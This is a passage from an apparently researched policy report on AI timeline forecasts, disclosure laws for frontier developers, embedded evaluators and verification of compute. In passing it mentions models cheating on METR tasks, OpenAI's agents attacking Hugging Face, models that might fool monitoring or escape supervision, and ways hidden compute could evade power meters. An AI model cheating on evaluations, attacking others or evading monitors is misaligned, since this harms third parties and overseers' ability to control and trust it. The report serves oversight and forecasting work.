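The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's figure. In those runs, the median date for a *superhuman AI researcher* is February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

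Filtering the runs assumes that the equations are right and that unusual inputs explain the surprise. But a result that a model gave a 4% chance is also evidence against the model. Suppose an analyst had been 80% confident in it and had given the other 20% to a rival model, under which the result had a 30% chance. Afterwards her confidence in the original should be

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%

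Using only filtered runs from the original model therefore leaves out the explanation she should now find more likely. Lifland and colleagues look for reasons their model was wrong and say they could not reach strong conclusions.

The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4 when it included all developers' models, and 80% of that increase would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. A speed-up of that size would have been much less surprising under the model.

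### Panels and scenarios

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its expert panel in April and May 2026. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

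The 2050 median is conditional, so it makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Half of the 80% probability falls before 2050, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by that year. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

Panellists, unlike a trend line, can account for hidden models, but most can only guess about them. If they all rely on the same public scores, averaging their answers does not remove the error they share. Forecasting platforms, where anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time, react faster to news but have the same weakness.

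A scenario turns each guess about hidden facts into a definite number. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives figures for China's share of compute and for how much AI speeds up research inside the leading company. The whole story is unlikely to come true, even if each detail is likely. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

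The AI Futures Project therefore grades the scenario mainly by its pace. In August 2026, it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's gap of about six months between the leading American and Chinese models was close to the seven months that the ECI showed. But the scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and this had not happened.

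The August assessment put AI's speed-up of research well behind schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead, based on METR's report. Some of the change may be real progress between the two dates, but much of it probably comes from METR having seen data that the August assessment lacked, so the August grade partly reflected what outsiders did not know.

### Definitions and evidence

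The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, which explains some of the gap between them. An AI could replace AI researchers without being able to replace lawyers or architects. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. Lifland and colleagues give such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas the panel's answers imply about 40% by 2050.

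Definitions explain little of this difference. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, which would make the AI Futures date later, but the panel's requirement that AI do so in every occupation would make the panel's date later. The conditions matter more, because the AI Futures figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who accepts 50% on that assumption, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the milestone, would put the overall probability at 35% (0.7 × 0.5).

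The AI Futures Project admits that before August it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed no slowdowns. Anyone who averaged the forecasters' dates may have combined forecasts based on different assumptions.

Newer evidence accounts for part of the remaining disagreement, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. If the panel's median moved by the same amount, it would still be 2047. Most of the disagreement therefore predates the report and is probably about how to interpret evidence that both groups already had.

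Readers of the same report also disagree. Using the AI Futures Project's definition, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds data from Google and newer figures from OpenAI to his earlier case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies.

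Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. The main question is whether progress on such tasks is enough to speed up research as a whole. METR's staff looked at that question inside Anthropic, so their view of that company is better informed than Naam's, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
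|---|---|---|
| ECI trend, from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 | 164–170 by November 2026 | The record is 174, partly perhaps because of a new fitting method |
| Greenblatt, for mid-2025 | Saw a case for an 8-hour horizon | GPT-5 had 2.3 hours, later revised to 3.6 |
| Cotra, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15–40 | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
| Kokotajlo, for November 2026 | Under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's report implies about 1.7 |

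The first row extends the trend that Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 of their units a year with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or about 11 to 16 ECI points. They also found that the same method, applied in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have produced a slightly low forecast. The method extrapolates from past data, so it cannot account for the effect of a new training method.

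A change in trend is also hard to detect quickly. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the pace of progress doubled, and their method detected this within two to three months when the noise was moderate. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If real accelerations were as common as steady periods and the method detected nearly all of them, more than a quarter of its alarms would still be false.

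Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 had not been very fast, despite good arguments that it would be. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026, according to thezvi, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below what METR's report implies. His errors went in both directions, so adding a year or two to every forecast would not have corrected them.

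In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by December. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too low.

Even now, no one can score that forecast unambiguously. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is consistent with her range, but its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. Unless forecasters set such scoring rules in advance, the result will be open to dispute.

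Revisions can also reveal a bias. If forecasters have used their evidence fully, they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the project's forecasts moved earlier again in August and November. thezvi complains that many people should have made these changes months before METR's report. The panel may also be slow to update. In a separate 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The AI Futures Project's three moves toward earlier dates are too few to prove a bias, and the team had previously moved its dates later.

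### Whether wide ranges are any use

This record is the main argument for wide ranges, because a narrow range would imply knowledge that nobody outside the companies had. Experienced forecasters erred in both directions within eighteen months, and several of the surprises came from inside companies, where outsiders could not have looked.

The usual reply is that a range from next year to the end of the century tells nobody what to do. A forecaster can also avoid ever being wrong by making every range enormous. Statisticians discourage this with an *interval score*, where lower is better. For a range that should contain the truth 60% of the time, it is:

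score = width + 5 × distance by which the truth falls outside

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide. A rival forecast of 5 to 160 hours would be 5 doublings wide. If the true horizon is 16 hours, Cotra's range scores 1.4 and the rival's scores 5. If it is 71 hours, Cotra's range misses by 0.83 doublings and scores 5.6, slightly worse than the rival's 5. The rule penalises width but also penalises bad misses heavily, so a very wide range beats a narrower one only when the narrower one is badly wrong.

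Even a wide range is sometimes enough for a decision. In all three of Epoch AI's scenarios, more than 60 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A regulator with a fixed threshold at that level can conclude that it will need either more staff or a higher threshold. It can't use the same projection to decide how many people to hire, because 528 models would require far more staff than 61.

Whether a wide forecast range is useful for a milestone such as the superhuman AI researcher depends on what preparation costs. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 20. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above 5%, so a range of 10% to 60% is enough to justify it. If the only available measure costs 10 units, the chance has to exceed 50%, which falls inside the range, so the forecast doesn't show whether to act. The objection to wide ranges is therefore right for expensive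 or irreversible measures, but choosing one convenient number from inside the range would not make those decisions safer.

### Making forecasts conditional on what is hidden

A more useful response is to split the wide range according to the facts that are missing. The public ECI record was 174 in November 2026. Where the best public and internal models will be a year later depends on the true pace and on how long developers hold models back:

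| ECI points a year | Best public model, November 2027 | Best internal model, 6-week delay | Best internal model, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, the recent trend | 189 | 191 | 197 |
| 21, if progress is 1.4 times as fast | 195 | 197 | 206 |
| 28.5, if it is 1.9 times as fast | 203 | 206 | 217 |

These illustrations assume a steady pace, a constant delay and a speed-up on Anthropic's index that carries over to Epoch AI's. A reader can disagree with one assumption and keep the rest. For example, a reader who trusts METR's estimate for Anthropic but doubts that other developers have sped up can use the middle row, and one who learns that the delay is six weeks can ignore the last column.

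The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the pace and the delay. With a six-month delay, going from the slowest pace to the fastest adds 20 points. Lengthening the delay from six weeks to six months adds 11 points at the fastest pace. Evidence about the pace is therefore more useful here than evidence about the delay, although a constant delay of several years would reverse this.

A single headline range of 189 to 217 would include every number in the table but hide all of this. It would also combine public models with internal ones, and the difference between them is what customers, regulators and rival governments most need to see.

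## What developers disclose and what they could be required to disclose

Developers know how fast their internal models are improving and how long they hold them back from release, the two figures that would narrow these forecasts most. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make developers report some of what they know, and in September 2026 six American companies made voluntary pledges at the White House. Lawmakers wrote the laws to prevent disasters rather than to help outsiders measure progress, so they cover safety procedures in some detail but barely cover computing power.

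### What each rule reveals

| Rule | In force from | Capability | Internal use | Training compute | Chip stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Regulator sees test results for models on the market | Regulator sees mainly general procedures | Regulator can request it | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Public sees risk assessments at release | Regulator sees summaries of risk | Public can infer a minimum | Nothing |
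| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Nothing |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Evaluator may see it | Evaluator may see it | No specific pledge | No specific pledge |

The EU requires the most disclosure about training compute. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XI includes training compute and training time in the documentation that the Commission can request. The public gets much less information. The Commission must publish a list of models with "systemic risk", most of which would qualify because of their compute, but a listing shows only that a model is probably above the threshold, not how far above. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute was 50 times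 the threshold.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. A company that publishes documents as a covered developer therefore reveals that it has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, but it doesn't have to say how far above.

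When a large developer releases a model, it has to publish the model's intended uses, the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another schedule that the developer sets out in writing.

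Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The public will see only anonymised totals, in a yearly report starting in 2027. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, they must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years.

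SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. This gives a published risk assessment more weight than an ordinary company announcement. But the ban doesn't obviously cover claims about how much code AI writes or how productive it makes staff, which forecasters rely on heavily.

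New York's law is almost identical, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duties. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on safety practices. What outsiders learn from it depends on each company's agreement with its evaluator.

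### How the laws treat models that stay inside the company

In their January 2026 analysis of these laws, Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the coverage of internal deployment.

Under the California and New York statutes, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no public report. Developers must review the risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results.

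It is also unclear how much EU rules require developers to disclose about their best internal models. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that most internally deployed models fall under it because a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. But they also write that regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of procedures for these models, because the Code of Practice requires detailed reports only for models placed on the market. If these models do count as placed on the market, developers should have to submit detailed reports on them too.

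The second gap arises because models change continually but are assessed only at fixed points. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it need not report anything before the next quarterly summary. The EU ties new assessments to changes in capability instead of the calendar, but this is less effective because the developer also decides which changes are material.

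The third gap is that regulators need some information before they know what else to demand. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that a company had a model worth asking about. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the companies, but it doesn't list their internal models.

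Even a regulator that knows what to ask may not get a full answer. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and sued OpenAI in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

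### A list of what to report

The EU Code asks developers to describe how they use a model to develop other models, and SB 53 asks for risk summaries, but neither specifies the facts that would make these reports comparable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of such facts.

| Category | Examples from the proposal | What outsiders could estimate from it |
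|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks of AI research and coding, share of internal inference | Lead over public models |
| Usage | How long models work without human direction, share of changes to training software that an expert reviews | How much research AI does alone |
| Safeguards | Whether a model can learn to fool the monitoring system | Reliability of the company's own records |
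| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access | Scale of internal use |

*Inference* means running a trained model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of the inference inside the company goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. If the figure rose from 10% to 60% in a quarter, outsiders could infer that staff had moved much of their work to a new model, even if the company had not announced one.

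The proposal allows developers to measure this share in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens, which can give very different results. Suppose an internal model produces 30% of a company's tokens but uses ten times as much computation per token as the other models. It would then account for 81% of the FLOP (3 ÷ 3.7). The company could cut its reported share from 81% to 30% by reporting tokens instead of FLOP, so a rule would have to specify one unit.

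The definition causes another problem. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense for assessing safety, because the work creates the risk. But a company that did all its research with its public model would report a share close to 100% even though it had no hidden lead. The share therefore helps in estimating a hidden lead only alongside another item on the list, how the internal models relate to the public ones.

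Benchmark scores would measure the lead more directly. Under the proposal, developers would report new scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. If scores rise by 15 to 28.5 ECI points a year, 90-day-old scores would be 4 to 7 points out of date, about half of what a six-month delay before release would hide. The two benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be too easy for the best models, which would make the scores less informative than this calculation implies.

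### What disclosure costs

Companies have real reasons to object to disclosure. If a developer reported a sudden change in how it divides its compute, competitors could infer that it had started a large training run, months before the model comes out. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a model trying to escape supervision, get around them. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to automate their own research faster.

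They suggest three ways to limit the damage. A developer can tell regulators at once and the public later, publish a summary instead of exact figures, or give the sensitive part only to regulators and trusted evaluators.

Delayed disclosure works best for facts that lose their commercial value quickly, such as the start of a training run. It works poorly for capability scores when progress is accelerating.

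A summary can be enough to answer some of the questions in earlier sections without revealing individual companies' figures. If the five developers Epoch AI covers each reported their chips to a regulator, and the regulator published only the total, analysts could check the estimate of 6.1 million H100e without learning any company's share. Each developer could subtract its own chips from the total, but would learn only the combined figure for the other four. If the group had only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure.

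Confidential reports protect secrets best but are the least useful to outside forecasters. METR tried a compromise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, which included non-public information only where the companies approved it. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of when models are released, so a company can't wait until it has a success to show. This removes one source of bias, but the companies could still keep information out of the public report.

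The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because secrecy can also cause a race. American estimates of Soviet missiles were much too high in the late 1950s, and better disclosure would have reduced the apparent need to catch up. A disclosure slows competition if the true figure is lower than rivals expected and speeds it up if the figure is higher.

In November 2026 OpenAI accepted some of these costs voluntarily. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pre-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but argues that developers urgently need shared safety measures. The measure is the *log-perplexity*:

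log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and a lower score is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

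The chart is valuable evidence about the pace of pre-training because it includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Post-training produced most of the progress between them, and this measure does not capture it.

Comparing developers would be difficult too. Suppose two models predict the same code equally well, but the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 80. If the first scores 0.76 per token, both have a total of 76, so the second scores 0.95 per token and looks almost as weak as GPT-3.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but developers would also have to use the same test text, and no other company has published comparable figures.

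### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

None of these rules would show how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, because the cloud companies have that information. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

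Such a rule could greatly narrow King's range for rented compute, which runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Suppose American companies own 7 million of those 9 million and, according to their records, rent 800,000 to Chinese customers. Even if Chinese companies rented all 2 million H100e held by other owners, the total could not exceed 2.8 million. That limit would rule out more than two-thirds of the original range without any new evidence about the other owners.

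The cloud company would have to find out and record who controls each customer, as well as the customer's name, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. It would also have to record both the number of chips and how long they were rented. A total of 73 million chip-hours could mean 8,300 chips for a year or 100,000 for a month, and only the second would make a very large training run possible.

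An American rule would still miss some of the trade. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal is with a Japanese cloud company. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia could also fall outside the rule if a foreign subsidiary runs it and the rule covers only American entities. Cloud customers have legitimate reasons to keep their plans private, but a government could publish the total for each country without naming customers.

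### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Such *embedded* evaluators can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it, instead of testing a version the company has chosen to hand over.

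Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there were no standards yet for access or reporting. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

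The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

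Anthropic announced better terms for METR ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow studies and need approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the third level, with similar publication rights and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

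OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented arrangement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
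| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained to NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice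 of evaluators but agrees that they lack employee-level access.

Access to staff matters because employees know which questions to ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe their former colleagues may say less to the evaluators who arrived a month later.

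Embedded evaluators have already improved the evidence on the pace of development. METR was working inside Anthropic when it estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. OpenAI's first phase is unlikely to produce a comparable figure, because it concentrates on alignment and safeguards. Evidence on compute is less likely to improve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and without the model architecture METR can't calculate training compute from the number of active parameters. A broad statement, such as whether a model took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, would help competitors little but would let outsiders check their guesses about Claude Mythos.

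Apollo's right to say what information is missing may be as useful to readers as any single finding. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then widen their estimates where the missing information matters, rather than assume that silence means there is no problem.

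## Checking declarations and finding undeclared projects

Everything a developer reports, and most of what evaluators see inside a company, depends on what the developer has chosen or been required to declare. Verification is an outsider's check of these declarations. It includes confirming that a known data centre holds the chips and does the work its owner reports, and finding sites and projects that nobody reported. The two tasks need different methods because confirming every declared chip doesn't show whether any were left off the list.

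Most research on verification is about possible agreements between governments, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. The checks used to verify such an agreement would also provide measurements of chips and training compute.

### Checking what a declared site holds

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues the available methods and recommends tracking individual chips rather than data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and several sites can train one model together, but only a few companies make advanced chips. A registry could record each chip at the factory, and inspectors could then confirm that it stays where its owner says.

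Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the country let them in. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the registered chips at a large site were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the design of a declared data centre, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

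Inspectors could also check a chip's location without a visit. A server sends the chip a request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would prove that a chip registered in Malaysia had not moved to mainland China. This check could have shown how many of Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia, but not who was renting them. It depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the check.

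### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they compute. In *compute accounting*, the owner logs each chip's work, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether they get the same results. Any work the owner hid must fit within the chip-hours that remain unexplained.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can account for all but 300,000 of them. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed, the unaccounted hours would allow about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a month, or 5 × 10²⁴ a year. That is half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so two such sites working together could reach it in a year. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unaccounted hours across all sites. For the reruns, they also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the owner's code and data, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a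 tall order".

Limiting network traffic requires less access to secrets. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send and receive mostly text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a slow one to the outside. Such a group could serve users but not efficiently join a larger training run. It could still train a model on its own, but 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

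Small leaks would not defeat this limit. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates that copying a 70-billion-parameter model through a leak of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

| Check | What it measures | What it limits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Chips present | Chips that have left the site | Immediate, with access |
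| Location check | Reply time | Distance from a known server | Needs more secure chips |
| Compute accounting | Results of repeated work | Unexplained chip-hours | Needs a trusted data centre |
| Traffic limit | Data entering and leaving | Training shared with other chips | Small changes to existing technology, with access |
| Power meter | Electricity | Total computation, loosely | Meters exist, but supporting checks do not |

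Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and record or restrict its work. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but they did not predict that anyone would do so. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to trust a chip's own readings does not yet exist.

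### How much a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable avoids this problem, because the reading never passes through hardware that the owner controls. Kimpson and colleagues asked how tightly it limits the amount of computation. The electricity that a chip uses is roughly:

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of computation. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's operating speed. On an Nvidia A100 working with 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule.

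Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that a meter reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, this share is 116%. It can exceed 100% because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case occurs when declared 16-bit work fills 42% of the capacity, leaving 58% of the time for hidden 8-bit work at double speed.

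The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that real workloads may be unable to reach, because it sets several uncertain quantities to their worst values at once, which may be physically impossible. In an experiment, hidden work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity still produced an acceptable reading. The true worst case for this chip is therefore only partially identified, as lying between 0.41 and 1.16.

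The bound already assumes that the inspector trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared format. The bound tightens if the inspector knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above.

| Further condition | Bound | Operations that 100,000 A100s could hide in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Inspectors rerun the declared work and measure its energy use | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
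| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead is better known | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is an illustration that applies the paper's result for one chip to a whole site, which the paper does not do. If the result held for a whole site, even the tightest bound would still allow a training run above 10²⁵ operations.

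Inspectors cannot yet achieve the lower bounds. Rerunning the declared work helps only if they know the chip's operating speed, and no method for checking that is ready to use. If they don't know the speed, the bound stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspectors' hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the owner's. The third condition concerns what the hidden work is, which an inspector cannot observe. The measurements cover only one chip model. They come from the chip's own energy counter, and an external meter could give a looser bound.

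A meter is better for checking that chips are idle. On the paper's figures, the bound for a machine with no declared work is about 0.26, and a chip with its power cut off can't compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore treats shutting a site down as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

### Looking for chips and sites that nobody declared

Supply-chain accounting starts from all the chips ever made and subtracts those with a known owner. It works best for new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

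Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to a known company. Koopmanschap and Barten, who call these units chips, expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100e is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, so accounting for chips would not be enough to rule out a very large secret project. However, many of the missing chips probably belong to small companies that aren't hiding them.

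Satellite images can reveal a site without help from the country being watched. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This is the closest they get to a measured detection rate, but it comes from one small study of sites that nobody had tried to hide. Electricity records can also help identify large, steady users, but factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand.

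A 10 MW site can run about 10,000 H100e. In three months at 40% utilisation, these could do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a thirtieth of the guesses for Claude Mythos. Images are therefore more likely to expose a project that competes with today's leaders than one that only matches the models of 2023. They will become less useful for finding leading projects as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, in three years a site of this size could do what now takes 27 times as many chips.

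Concealment makes detection less certain for sites of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

People who know about a project may reveal it even when its buildings show no sign of it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They rate human intelligence, meaning information from people with inside knowledge, as highly feasible within a year. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network of small sites would need technicians at tens of thousands of locations, and that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent.

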